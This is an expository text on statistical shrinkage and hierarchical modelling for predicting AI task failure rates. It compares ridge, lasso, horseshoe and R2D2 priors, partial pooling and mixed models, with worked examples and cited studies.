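The 60 tasks in the constructed example support only about two parameters, but the evaluator has eight candidates. The evaluator could drop six of them, or keep all eight and give them smaller coefficients than the ones that fit the data best, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. Dropping a predictor is an extreme form of shrinkage. *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage* (van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues, 2025) notes that discarding predictors in advance amounts to giving them an infinite penalty.

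### Why a smaller coefficient can predict better

Suppose b is an unbiased estimate of a coefficient whose true value is β, and its variance is v. If the evaluator multiplies b by a number s between 0 and 1, the expected squared errors are

error of b = v

error of s × b = s²v + (1 − s)²β²

Multiplying the estimate by s reduces its chance variation but makes it too small on average, which adds the term with β². When s is slightly below 1, the reduction is larger than the addition, so a little shrinkage always helps.

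For example, suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and the evaluator has standardised each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across tasks. At a failure rate of 0.3, the variance of a coefficient is then about 1/(0.21 × n). With 109 effective runs, the variance is 0.044 and the standard error is 0.21. Halving the estimate reduces the expected squared error from 0.044 to 0.033 if the true coefficient is 0.3, but raises it to 0.171 if the true coefficient is 0.8.

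Halving helps when the true coefficient is smaller than about 1.7 standard errors, which is 0.36 here, and does harm when it is larger. The best multiplier is β²/(β² + v), which is 0.67 for a true coefficient of 0.3 and 0.94 for one of 0.8. This multiplier depends on β, which the evaluator is trying to estimate, so every shrinkage method has to set the amount of shrinkage some other way.

### Penalties and their priors

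*Uniform shrinkage* multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor S after an ordinary fit. The analyst can calculate S as 1 − p/LR or estimate it with the bootstrap. The analyst then re-estimates the intercept so that the average prediction matches the observed failure rate. For eight parameters and 60 tasks, the expected S was about 0.70. A task with a predicted risk of 0.76 has log-odds about 2 above those of the overall failure rate. Multiplying by 0.70 reduces this difference to 1.4 and the predicted risk to about 0.63.

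Ridge regression and the lasso shrink the coefficients during the fitting. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood, ln L, they maximise

ridge: ln L − (λ/2) × (sum of the squared coefficients)

lasso: ln L − λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

The tuning parameter λ sets the amount of shrinkage, and both methods leave the intercept alone. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation.

Each penalty corresponds to a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible different values of a coefficient are before the analyst sees any outcomes. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which amounts to adding the log of the prior to ln L. The log of a normal density with mean 0 and variance 1/λ is −(λ/2)β² plus a constant, which is the ridge penalty. The lasso penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal. In both cases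 the penalised estimate is the most probable value given the prior and the data. Uniform shrinkage corresponds, at least approximately, to a normal prior whose variances and covariances are proportional to those of the estimates. An S of 0.70 corresponds to a prior variance 2.3 times the sampling variance.

The next table shows what each method does to three estimates with a standard error of 0.21. The ridge and lasso priors both have a standard deviation of 0.5.

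| Ordinary estimate | Uniform, S = 0.70 | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Ridge multiplies each of these estimates by 0.85. The lasso subtracts 0.12 from each and sets any smaller estimate to exactly zero, so it also selects predictors.

*Firth's correction* has no tuning parameter. It adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. This is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior, which favours coefficients that keep predicted risks away from 0 and 1. In a model with only an intercept, the correction is the same as adding half a failure and half a success to the data. Ten successes in ten runs then give an estimated failure rate of 0.5/11, or 0.045, instead of 0. Because the correction pulls predictions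 towards 0.5, analysts often re-estimate the intercept afterwards. With plenty of data, it shrinks coefficients only slightly.

The results of ridge and the lasso depend on the units of the predictors. Measuring working time in hours instead of minutes makes its coefficient 60 times larger and the penalty on it much heavier, so analysts standardise the predictors first. Van de Wiel and colleagues instead code yes-or-no predictors as −1 and 1, because their standard deviations can be unstable in small datasets. With this coding, the coefficient for internet access is half the difference in log-odds between tasks with and without it.

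### Checking a prior before seeing the outcomes

A prior on log-odds is easier to judge as a range of odds ratios. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts 95% of coefficients between −0.98 and 0.98. Within that range, a rise of one standard deviation in a standardised predictor multiplies the odds of failure by between 0.38 (e^−0.98) and 2.7 (e^0.98). For a task with a failure risk of 0.3, the new risk would be between 0.14 and 0.53.

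This sounds reasonable for instruction length but may be too narrow for human working time, which other evaluations have already linked to failure. In the invented equation from the beginning, each doubling of working time added 0.5 to the log-odds. If the standard deviation across tasks is two doublings, the standardised coefficient is 1.0, at the edge of the range.

A prior that looks sensible for each coefficient can still be unreasonable for the model as a whole. In a *prior predictive check*, the evaluator looks for this by simulating evaluations from the prior:

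1. Draw an intercept and eight coefficients from their priors.
2. Calculate the failure risk of each of the 60 tasks from its actual predictor values.
3. Simulate ten runs per task, and record the overall failure rate, the AUROC and the number of tasks that always fail or always succeed.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and change the prior if most of the simulated evaluations look implausible.

Suppose the evaluator gives every coefficient a prior standard deviation of 10, hoping that a prior this wide will have no influence. With eight uncorrelated predictors, the log-odds then have a standard deviation of about 28 across tasks. About 87% of tasks would have a risk below 1% or above 99%, which is a strong assumption about the evaluation and very unlikely to be true.

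With a standard deviation of 0.5 per coefficient, the log-odds vary by about 1.4 and the AUROC is typically about 0.8. Even that is optimistic, since the sample-size calculation assumed 0.74 and some failure models reached only about 0.6 on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35. The evaluator can make all these adjustments without looking at any outcomes, so they don't use up any information in the data.

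### The horseshoe prior

Ridge applies the same prior to every coefficient. If two of the eight predictors matter and six don't, one standard deviation can't suit them all, because a prior narrow enough to remove the noise also shrinks the two real effects. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, describe two kinds of prior for this situation. The *spike-and-slab* prior assumes that each coefficient is either exactly zero (or very close to it) or drawn from a wide distribution, the slab. It is easy to understand but slow to compute when there are many predictors, because it has to consider every combination of them. The *horseshoe* prior produces similar shrinkage with continuous distributions. It works as follows:

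1. Each coefficient has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ × λⱼ.
2. The global scale τ is the same for all predictors. A small τ pulls every coefficient towards zero.
3. Each predictor has its own local scale λⱼ, drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution. Half of the draws are below 1, but about 6% are above 10, so a few coefficients can stay large even when τ is small.
4. For uncorrelated standardised predictors, the result is roughly the ordinary estimate multiplied by 1 − κⱼ. The shrinkage factor κⱼ is 1/[1 + (τλⱼ/SE)²], where SE is the standard error of the coefficient.

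A κ of 1 means complete shrinkage to zero, and a κ of 0 means none. When τ equals the standard error, the prior distribution of κ peaks near 0 and 1 and dips between them, which gives the horseshoe its name.

Adding up 1 − κⱼ over all the predictors gives the effective number of non-zero coefficients. Its expected value under the prior is D × a/(1 + a), where D is the number of predictors and a is τ/SE. An evaluator who expects p₀ predictors to matter can set this equal to p₀ and solve for the global scale:

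τ₀ = [p₀/(D − p₀)] × SE

Piironen and Vehtari approximate the standard error in a logistic model as 1/√[nμ(1 − μ)], where μ is the overall event rate. This formula gives the value of 0.21 used above.

If the evaluator guesses that two of the eight parameters matter, the fraction is 2/6. With 109 effective runs, the standard error is 0.209, so τ₀ is one third of that, or 0.070. Counting all 600 runs would lower the standard error to 0.089 and τ₀ to 0.030. With 109 effective runs, a τ₀ of 0.030 corresponds to a guess that one parameter matters, not two, so the prior would shrink the effects more than the evaluator intended.

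The model must also allow for differences between tasks that the predictors don't explain, because changing τ₀ is not enough if the likelihood still treats the 600 runs as independent. The assumed standard error is then 0.089, but a useless predictor's estimate typically differs from zero by about 0.21. That is more than two assumed standard errors, so the prior can easily fail to shrink the coefficient much.

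With τ fixed at 0.070, a coefficient keeps 10% of its ordinary estimate if its local scale is 1, 50% if the scale is 3 and 92% if it is 10. The effective number of non-zero coefficients has a prior standard deviation of about 0.9, so the guess of two is fairly loose. Piironen and Vehtari recommend loosening it further by giving τ a half-Cauchy prior with scale τ₀. A common default for that scale is 1, but in the constructed example a τ of 1 would mean 6.6 relevant predictors out of eight, which is hardly any shrinkage.

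The original horseshoe barely shrinks large coefficients, which is a problem when the data determine them poorly. The *regularised horseshoe* therefore adds a slab of width c and replaces the prior variance τ²λⱼ² with

c²τ²λⱼ²/(c² + τ²λⱼ²)

When τλⱼ is much smaller than c, this prior is almost the same as the original. When τλⱼ is much larger, the variance approaches c², so even the largest coefficients have a normal prior with a standard deviation of about c. If τ is 0.070 and the local scale λⱼ is 100, the original prior has a standard deviation of 7, and a slab of width 1 reduces it to 0.99. That width still allows odds ratios from about 0.14 to 7.1. Piironen and Vehtari usually prefer to give c its own prior, so that the data can widen the slab.

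They tested these priors on four cancer datasets with 54 to 102 patients and between 1,536 and 7,129 predictors. With the original horseshoe, setting the scale from even a crude guess of the number of relevant predictors gave better predictions than using the default scale of 1. The regularised version predicted about as well as the original and caused far fewer computational problems. Both predicted better than the lasso, though sometimes only slightly. The lasso took less than a second, while the regularised horseshoe needed 30 to 60 minutes on the two largest datasets. Computing time would hardly matter with eight predictors, but the gain in accuracy might also be smaller, since there are far fewer useless predictors to remove.

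The formula for τ₀ assumes a linear model with uncorrelated, standardised predictors. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) warns that its model, for treatment effects in subgroups of patients, doesn't meet these assumptions, so it also reports the effects its prior implies. With a τ₀ of 0.03, these have a median size of 0.02, and 5% are larger than 0.68. A failure model has the same problem, because tasks with many files probably also have long instructions. When predictors are correlated, the horseshoe tends to keep one of them large and shrink the others, and the calculation may switch between several such solutions. Simulating from the prior is then safer than relying on the formula.

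### Priors on explained variance

An evaluator may find it hard to guess how many predictors matter. The R2D2 prior (R²-induced Dirichlet decomposition), which Piironen and Vehtari list as an alternative to the horseshoe, starts instead from R², the share of variance that all the predictors explain together.

In the basic version, which is for a linear model, the analyst gives R² a beta distribution, which can concentrate around any value between 0 and 1. Each R² implies a total prior variance for the coefficients, equal to R²/(1 − R²) times the noise variance. A Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1, then divides this total among the predictors. Depending on its settings, the predictors can receive nearly equal shares, or a few can receive almost all of the variance.

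The approximation used for the horseshoe also adapts this to a failure model. At a failure rate of 0.3, the noise variance on the log-odds scale is about 1/0.21, or 4.8, so an R² of 0.15 gives a total variance of 0.84. Dividing this equally among the eight coefficients would give each a standard deviation of 0.32, close to the 0.35 that the prior predictive check suggested. If the coefficient for human working time received 80% of the total, its standard deviation would be 0.82 and the others would have about 0.15 each.

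Adding predictors raises the expected R² under independent normal priors, but not under the R2D2 prior. With normal priors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, eight coefficients imply an R² of about 0.30, and 20 imply about 0.51, even though the extra predictors may contain no new information. The R2D2 prior is also convenient because it uses a guess of R², which the evaluator already needs for the sample-size calculation. The horseshoe prior is more natural when the evaluator has reason to believe that most predictors are useless.

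### Separation

Ordinary logistic regression sometimes has no best estimate. Suppose one of the four domains contains four tasks, and all 40 of their runs failed. If each run's predicted risk is 0.95, the probability of 40 failures is 0.13. At a risk of 0.99 it is 0.67, and at 0.999 it is 0.96. A larger coefficient for the domain always fits better, so no finite coefficient maximizes the likelihood. Statisticians call this *separation*, because a predictor, or a combination of predictors, perfectly separates some or all of the failures from the successes. Software may stop at a very large coefficient, and the model then predicts almost certain failure for every new task in the domain.

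A prior makes the estimate finite, but with so little evidence its value depends heavily on the prior. The next table shows the estimated risk for this domain if the risk elsewhere is 0.3. The last column uses the effective sample size of the 40 runs, which is about 7 at an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

| Method | Counting 40 runs | Counting 7 effective runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
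| Firth's correction | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

The four tasks can't show which of these figures is right. The normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes large differences between domains very unlikely, and four tasks are too few to outweigh it.

The original horseshoe gives little protection against separation because its tails are so heavy. Piironen and Vehtari simulated 30 cases with 100 predictors, one of which separated the two outcomes perfectly. Under the original horseshoe, that predictor's coefficient had no finite average, and the sampling algorithm failed numerically almost 200 times. The regularised horseshoe kept the coefficient within a sensible range and still shrank those of the 98 irrelevant predictors.

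Separation is especially common when a model has a separate coefficient for every task. If the failure rates in the constructed example follow a beta distribution, the AI system would succeed in all ten runs on about 23 of the 60 tasks and fail in all ten on about four. A model that estimated each task's log-odds separately would have no finite estimate for any of these 27 tasks.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* had a more severe version of this problem. The experiment compared two formats for presenting the same feedback to seven AI models, with 13 runs of each of 36 tasks in each format. In 81.9% of the combinations of model, task and format, the runs were either all correct or all wrong. A logistic model with task-level effects could not be estimated, so the author fitted a linear probability model, which adds up effects on the probability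 itself. This model always has a finite solution, and its coefficient is the difference in the share of correct runs between the two formats.

However, the model assumes normally distributed errors, which a 0-or-1 outcome can't have, so the author treated its p-values as nominal checks. Also, 42 of the 89 linear mixed-model fits, which covered token counts as well as correctness, were singular, meaning they estimated a variance of zero or a perfect correlation between task effects. The author based the conclusions on a simpler analysis, which averages each task's runs in each format and compares the averages across tasks. This works well for comparing two formats, but it doesn't predict individual runs. A linear probability model does, but it can give risks below 0 or above 1. For a failure model, keeping the logistic form and adding a prior makes more sense.

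### When the data choose the amount of shrinkage

The strongest objection to shrinkage is that small datasets are too noisy to show how much is needed. In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) predicted blood pressure from seven predictors in 262 people and used 1,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the uniform shrinkage factor. The estimate was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of these people, it was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21. The coefficients might therefore need to be shrunk by more than half, or not at all.

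The uncertainty also depended on how well the predictors explained the outcome. For a model of children's lung capacity with an R² of 0.81, 20 children were enough to estimate the factor to within about 0.1. Models of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an AI system fails, rarely come close to such an R², so their factor is harder to estimate.

Riley and colleagues also simulated datasets of 100 to 1,000 people, 500 for each size. Half of the people had the outcome, and 15 of the 20 predictors were noise. They applied uniform shrinkage, ridge, the lasso and elastic net, which is a mixture of ridge and the lasso. On new data the calibration slope was often far from 1, and in the smallest samples some methods gave slopes anywhere from about 0 to 5. A slope near 0 means that the predictions are almost worthless, and a slope of 5 means that shrinkage has pushed them much too close to the average.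 The smallest samples had 2.5 events per parameter, and the constructed example isn't much better, with about four independent failures per parameter.

*Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from simulations. Shrinkage improved the calibration slope on average but often made it more variable between datasets. Firth's correction shrank effects only a little, but did so consistently. Most worryingly, the estimated shrinkage was typically negatively correlated with the shrinkage the dataset needed.

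The formula S = 1 − p/LR shows how this can happen. With eight parameters and 109 effective runs, LR would be about 26 on average, which gives an S of 0.70. If chance patterns make the effects look stronger and raise LR to 36, S rises to 0.78 and shrinks the coefficients less, even though they are too large by luck and need more shrinkage than usual. If chance hides some of the real effects and LR falls to 18, S falls to 0.56 and shrinks coefficients that are already too small. Cross-validation can have the same problem, because the same chance patterns appear in both the fitting and test folds.

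Repeated runs make λ even harder to tune. If the evaluator cross-validates by leaving out random runs, other runs of the same tasks stay in the training data, and this leak of task identity leads to too little shrinkage. Leaving out whole tasks removes this bias, but the choice of λ is then very uncertain because it is based on only 60 tasks.

Better tuning helps somewhat. For ridge regression, Riley and colleagues found that λ varied less when they repeated the cross-validation in 200 bootstrap samples and used the median λ. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* compares this kind of tuning with standard tuning for ridge and the lasso, but at sample sizes close to those that would limit overfitting anyway. The constructed example has about a quarter of the runs it would need to reach those sample sizes.

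None of these studies recommends returning to ordinary logistic regression. Riley and colleagues accept that shrinkage predicts better on average, and Pavlou and colleagues find that it tends to raise the chance of an acceptable calibration slope. They object to treating shrinkage as a substitute for data. Riley and colleagues recommend using it when the sample is already large enough for an expected S of at least 0.9, so that errors in the amount of shrinkage do little damage. An evaluator who cannot get more tasks should still shrink the coefficients, but cannot be sure the model will be well calibrated.

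### When outside knowledge sets the prior

An evaluator can avoid tuning by fixing the prior before seeing the outcomes. Van de Wiel and colleagues tested a proposal by Sullivan and Greenland to give every coefficient in a small logistic model a normal prior with a variance of 0.5, which puts 95% of odds ratios between 0.25 and 4. Using this prior is the same as ridge regression with λ fixed at 2.

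The test used simulated datasets of 100 people, about half of whom had the outcome, and five correlated predictors. In the moderate-effects version, the predictors' coefficients were 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The weak effects were a third as large and the strong effects three times as large. For weak and moderate effects, the fixed prior was about as well calibrated as Firth's correction, and its predictions were generally somewhat more accurate. It shrank the strong effects too much. The largest true coefficient in that version was 2.4, more than three standard deviations from the centre of the prior.

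The error formula from the beginning shows how much a wrong prior increases the error in the constructed example. The entries below are expected squared errors for one coefficient, with 109 effective runs.

| Standard deviation of the prior | True coefficient 0 | True coefficient 0.3 | True coefficient 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.664 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| 2.5 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
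| No prior | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

A prior that is much too narrow can do far more harm than one that is too wide, which is about as bad as no prior. When the true coefficient is 1.0, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the estimate's error 15 times as large as it would be without a prior. A standard deviation of 0.5 reduces the error for any true coefficient below about 0.74 (an odds ratio of 2.1) and raises it only moderately at 1.0. An evaluator unsure which of two plausible priors to use should therefore choose the wider one.

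Another safeguard is to replace the fixed standard deviation with a separate one for each coefficient. In the same simulations, van de Wiel and colleagues drew these standard deviations from a half-Cauchy distribution with scale 0.5. This did better than Firth's correction when the effects were weak and about as well when they were moderate or strong. But small differences between the methods mean little, because each version of the simulation used only 50 datasets.

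Outside knowledge can also be as simple as which predictors are likely to matter. Van de Wiel and colleagues used 17 variables, five of them pure noise, to predict blood pressure in small subsets of a study with 21,570 participants. Ridge with a single penalty shrank the coefficient of body mass index, a strong predictor, too much because most of the other variables were weak. They then gave age, sex and body mass index one penalty and the other 14 variables another. With 100 participants, this reduced the average prediction error by 16%. Ridge with two penalties was as accurate with 50 participants as ridge with one penalty was with about 85 and ordinary regression was with about 135.

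Assigning the variables to the two groups at random gave about the same accuracy as a single penalty, so useless prior knowledge did little harm. Leaving three randomly chosen variables unpenalized was worse, because the method could no longer shrink them if they turned out to be weak. In the constructed example, the evaluator might put human working time in one group and the other seven parameters in another. But the accuracy results come from a continuous outcome, which contains more information per person than a record of success or failure. Estimating two penalties from 60 tasks could make tuning unreliable again. Fixing two prior standard deviations, perhaps 1 for working time and 0.3 for the rest, avoids this problem.

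An evaluator can also centre a prior on a value other than zero. If earlier evaluations suggest a coefficient of about 1.0 for working time, the evaluator can centre the prior on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true coefficient for the new system were only 0.3, the expected error would be 0.043, about the same as without a prior. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected error would be 0.33, because the model would mostly reproduce the old result.

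Even a correct guess about how many predictors matter can lead to too much shrinkage. Piironen and Vehtari simulated 400 coefficients, of which 20 were not zero, and used the true number to set the global scale of the horseshoe prior. This prior worked very well when the real effects were at least six times the standard error. At four times the standard error, it was less accurate than looser priors, because some of the noise was about as large as the real effects and counted toward the 20 non-zero coefficients the prior allowed for.

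Using a fixed prior avoids tuning only if the evaluator doesn't change it after seeing how well it predicts. An evaluator who tries standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and reports whichever validates best has tuned the prior on 60 tasks. It is better to choose one prior in advance for the main analysis and publish the predictions under the other two alongside it. If a task's predicted risk is 0.35 under one prior and 0.75 under another, anyone using the prediction should know that the runs contain too little information to settle it.

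## Sharing information across tasks and systems

Shrinkage reduces the coefficients of predictors because large estimates from small datasets are often partly due to chance. Estimated failure rates for individual tasks have the same problem. If a system succeeds in all ten runs of a task, its failure rate on that task is probably low, but chance may have made it look lower than it is. The results from the other 59 tasks help the evaluator estimate how much chance contributed.

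### Three estimates of a task's failure rate

An evaluator can estimate a task's failure rate from that task's runs alone, use the overall rate for every task, or combine the two. Combining the two is called *partial pooling*. The simplest way to do it is the *beta-binomial model*, which assumes that the tasks' failure rates follow a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), and that each task's runs fail independently at that task's rate. The mean failure rate is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(a + b + 1).

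In the constructed example, a mean of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 give Beta(0.3, 0.7). Under this distribution, about 43% of tasks have failure rates below 0.1 and about 8% have rates above 0.9. After y failures in m runs, Bayes' rule gives an estimated failure rate of

(a + y)/(a + b + m) = (0.3 + y)/(1 + m)

The other tasks therefore count as much as one extra run, which is 0.3 of a failure and 0.7 of a success.

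| Runs of the task | Failures | Own runs alone | One rate for all | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no estimate | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.936 |

The difference between 0 and 0.027 matters because about 23 of the 60 tasks would have no failures in ten runs. If the evaluator ran each of these another ten times, about six of the 230 runs would fail. A model that predicted zero risk would have an infinite log loss after the first failure. Data from the other tasks also reduces the uncertainty, lowering the 95% upper limit for a task with ten successes from 26% to about 12%.

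Partial pooling helps most when tasks have few runs. With one run per task, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 32 percentage points for both simpler estimates and 23 for partial pooling. With ten runs, the error is 10.2 points for the task's own rate and 9.8 for partial pooling.

Pooling matters more when tasks are similar. The other tasks count as much as (1 − ρ)/ρ extra runs of the task being estimated, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. If ρ were 0.1, they would count as nine extra runs, and a task with ten successes would have an estimated failure rate of 14%.

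Evaluators have to estimate a and b from the same data. The usual method chooses the values that make the observed failure counts of all 60 tasks most probable. The probability of y failures in m runs is

C(m, y) × B(a + y, b + m − y)/B(a, b)

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose y runs from m, and B is the beta function. Errors in these estimates do limited damage here. If the correlation were 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate for a task with ten successes would be 3.9% or 1.9% instead of 2.7%.

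### Adding predictors

The beta-binomial model gives every untested task the same 30% risk, however hard the task looks. A logistic model with a *random intercept* can also use the predictors:

log-odds of failure = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₈x₈ + u

The random intercept u is the same for all runs of a task and represents whatever makes the task harder or easier than expected from its predictors. Analysts usually assume u is normally distributed across tasks, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this kind of model a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). "Mixed" means it has both *fixed effects*, the coefficients that are the same for every task, and *random effects*, which differ between tasks.

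Because the random intercepts share a distribution, the model avoids separation, and even tasks that always succeed or always fail have finite estimates.

Suppose σ is 2, and the predictors give one task log-odds of failure of −1.5 and another 1.5. If the system then succeeds in all ten runs of each task, the estimated failure rates are about 5% and 10%. The predictors still affect the estimates, but only slightly compared with the ten results. They matter far more for a task with no runs.

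### Predicting a new task

For a tested task, the model can estimate the random intercept from the task's runs. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) calls a prediction that uses this estimate a conditional predicted probability. A new task has no runs from which to estimate its random intercept, so the prediction has to average over all the values the intercept could have.

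If the predictors give a new task log-odds of −1.5, its failure probability is 0.18 if it is a typical task, with u = 0. But the average over all tasks with these predictor values is 0.285 when σ is 2, because the harder tasks raise the average more than the easier ones lower it. A task with u = 2 has a failure probability of 0.62, 0.44 above the typical task, while a task with u = −2 has a failure probability of 0.03, only 0.15 below it.

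To calculate the average, the evaluator can

1. draw several thousand values of u from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ;
2. add each value to the task's log-odds and convert the sum to a probability;
3. average the probabilities, not the log-odds.

A common shortcut divides the log-odds by √(1 + 0.346σ²) and converts the result. It gives 0.27 here, slightly too low.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, warn that analysts often set the random intercept to zero instead. Doing so would predict 182 failures in 1,000 runs, each on a different new task with log-odds of −1.5, when about 285 would occur. For tasks with log-odds of 1.5, it would predict a risk of 0.82 when the average is 0.715. The predictions are too extreme in both directions, with a calibration slope of about 0.61 for these two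 groups. An evaluator could easily mistake this for overfitting, even though the coefficients in this example are correct.

For the same reason, coefficients in a random-intercept model are larger than those in an ordinary logistic model of the same data, by a factor of about 1.5 when σ is 2. A prior chosen for ordinary logistic regression should be wider by about the same factor.

### Do mixed models predict new tasks better?

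A mixed model's estimates of the random effects are no help with a new task, so its advantage there is less obvious. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, compared linear mixed models with ordinary linear regression for continuous outcomes. In their medical setting, the groups are hospitals rather than tasks. They divide the squared prediction error in a new group into three parts:

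- error in the fixed effects;
- the new group's unknown random effects;
- remaining variation within the group.

The last two parts are the same for both methods, so a mixed model can only do better by estimating the fixed effects more accurately. It does this by allowing for the correlation within groups when it weights the observations.

In simulations with 200 observations from ten groups, the mixed model reduced prediction error by about 1% with three predictors and 17% with 50. The number of groups had a large effect on accuracy. Adding 800 observations to the same ten groups reduced the mixed model's error only from 5.47 to 5.45, while adding 800 observations from 40 new groups reduced it to 5.05. Even with perfect coefficients, the error would be 5.

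The researchers also predicted how long patients stayed in intensive care, training on ten hospitals and testing on 20 others. The mixed model's error was 5.0% lower in the new hospitals and 10.1% lower for new patients in the training hospitals, where it could use the hospital effects. The researchers had deliberately chosen hospitals with unusual lengths of stay, so they call the 5% a stress-test result and do not expect the same gain at a typical hospital.

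Most of these simulated and medical predictors varied within groups. In the constructed example, every predictor describes the whole task and every task has ten runs, so a linear mixed model would give exactly the same coefficients as ordinary regression. A logistic mixed model has larger coefficients, but after averaging over the random intercept, its predictions for new tasks would probably be similar to ordinary logistic regression's. The mixed model would still give more accurate standard errors and better predictions for tested tasks.

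Earlier research on logistic models is broadly consistent with this. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2013 study found that random-intercept models ranked people better than standard models only when the predictions included the group effects. A 2020 simulation found that random-intercept models were better calibrated, even in new medical centres.

### Effects that differ between tasks

A random intercept makes a task harder or easier by the same amount in every run. A *random slope* allows a predictor's effect to differ between tasks as well. For a prompt setting x that varies within tasks, the equation is

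log-odds of failure = α + βx + u₀ + u₁x

where u₁ is the difference between the setting's effect on this task and its average effect. Suppose the setting changes the log-odds by −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across tasks. It then reduces failures overall but increases them on about 27% of tasks. A model with only a random intercept would miss this.

None of the eight predictors in the constructed example can have a random slope by task, because each task has only one value of each predictor. Slopes could vary by domain, but there are only four domains.

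In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a random slope added little when effects varied only slightly between groups. A random intercept alone reduced error by 3.2% compared with ordinary regression, and adding a random slope increased the reduction to 3.5%. When effects varied strongly, adding the slope increased the reduction from 1.8% to 4.0%. The researchers suggest starting with a random intercept and adding slopes only when there is a substantive reason and enough groups.

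### Estimating the spread with few groups

A mixed model pulls task estimates together by an amount that depends on σ, the standard deviation between tasks. If the estimate of σ is too small, the model treats real differences between tasks as chance, and if it is too large, the model hardly pools them at all. Data from only a few tasks provide little information about σ, however many runs each task has.

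Even if the evaluator knew every group's log-odds of failure exactly, the 95% interval for their standard deviation, σ, would run from 0.85 to 1.22 times the estimate with 60 groups, from 0.69 to 1.83 times with ten, and from 0.57 to 3.7 times with four. Real data are less informative, because the log-odds of failure for a task that always succeeds could be −4 or −10. In the constructed example, σ would have to be about 2.8 in a model without predictors to match the intraclass correlation of 0.5, though that value depends partly on the assumption that the random intercepts are normally distributed.

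A prior on σ rules out implausible values and prevents an estimate of exactly zero, which would remove all remaining differences between tasks from the model. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. About 95% of its values are less than twice its scale, so a scale of 2 would suit the tasks in the constructed example, while a scale of 0.1 would pull their estimates much too close together.

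In one example in *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the standard deviation between domains. They fitted the model to 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated success rates of 0.47 and 0.84, which differ by 1.8 in log-odds. Even if the standard deviation were 0.2, near the top of the prior's range, two domains would rarely differ by more than about 0.55. The thousands of answers outweighed the prior, but a few dozen probably would not have.

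### HiBayES and NIST's mixed models

HiBayES is the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework and software for analysing AI evaluations. It fits Bayesian models with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. It partially pools the estimates at each level. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating from the prior, fitting the model, checking that the calculation has converged, and then comparing models by their estimated accuracy on new data.

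In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet example, averaging all the answers would give about 0.78, because there were many more reasoning answers than coding answers. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains and had a much wider interval. The midpoint makes sense if coding and reasoning matter equally to the evaluator. An evaluator who expects mostly reasoning tasks should give reasoning more weight.

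The framework's test on GAIA used ten runs per task, which makes it closer to the constructed example. UK AISI's research summary, *HiBayES*, describes the results as bimodal, with some tasks always solved and others never solved. A beta-binomial model fitted better than an ordinary binomial one, as expected when so many tasks are at the extremes.

Luettgau and colleagues describe the framework as suitable for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Partial pooling makes estimates from such small datasets more stable, but the results then depend more on the prior and on the assumption that the groups are comparable.

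One of the framework's rules for comparing two AI systems is also risky with so little data. It treats their performance as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. Suppose one system has a failure rate of 0.3 on 60 tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.39. If another system fails at the same rate on only six tasks, its interval would be roughly 0.03 to 0.57. The two would count as equivalent, even though the second system might fail almost twice as often as the first. It is safer to estimate the difference in failure rates and check whether every value in its interval is too small to matter.

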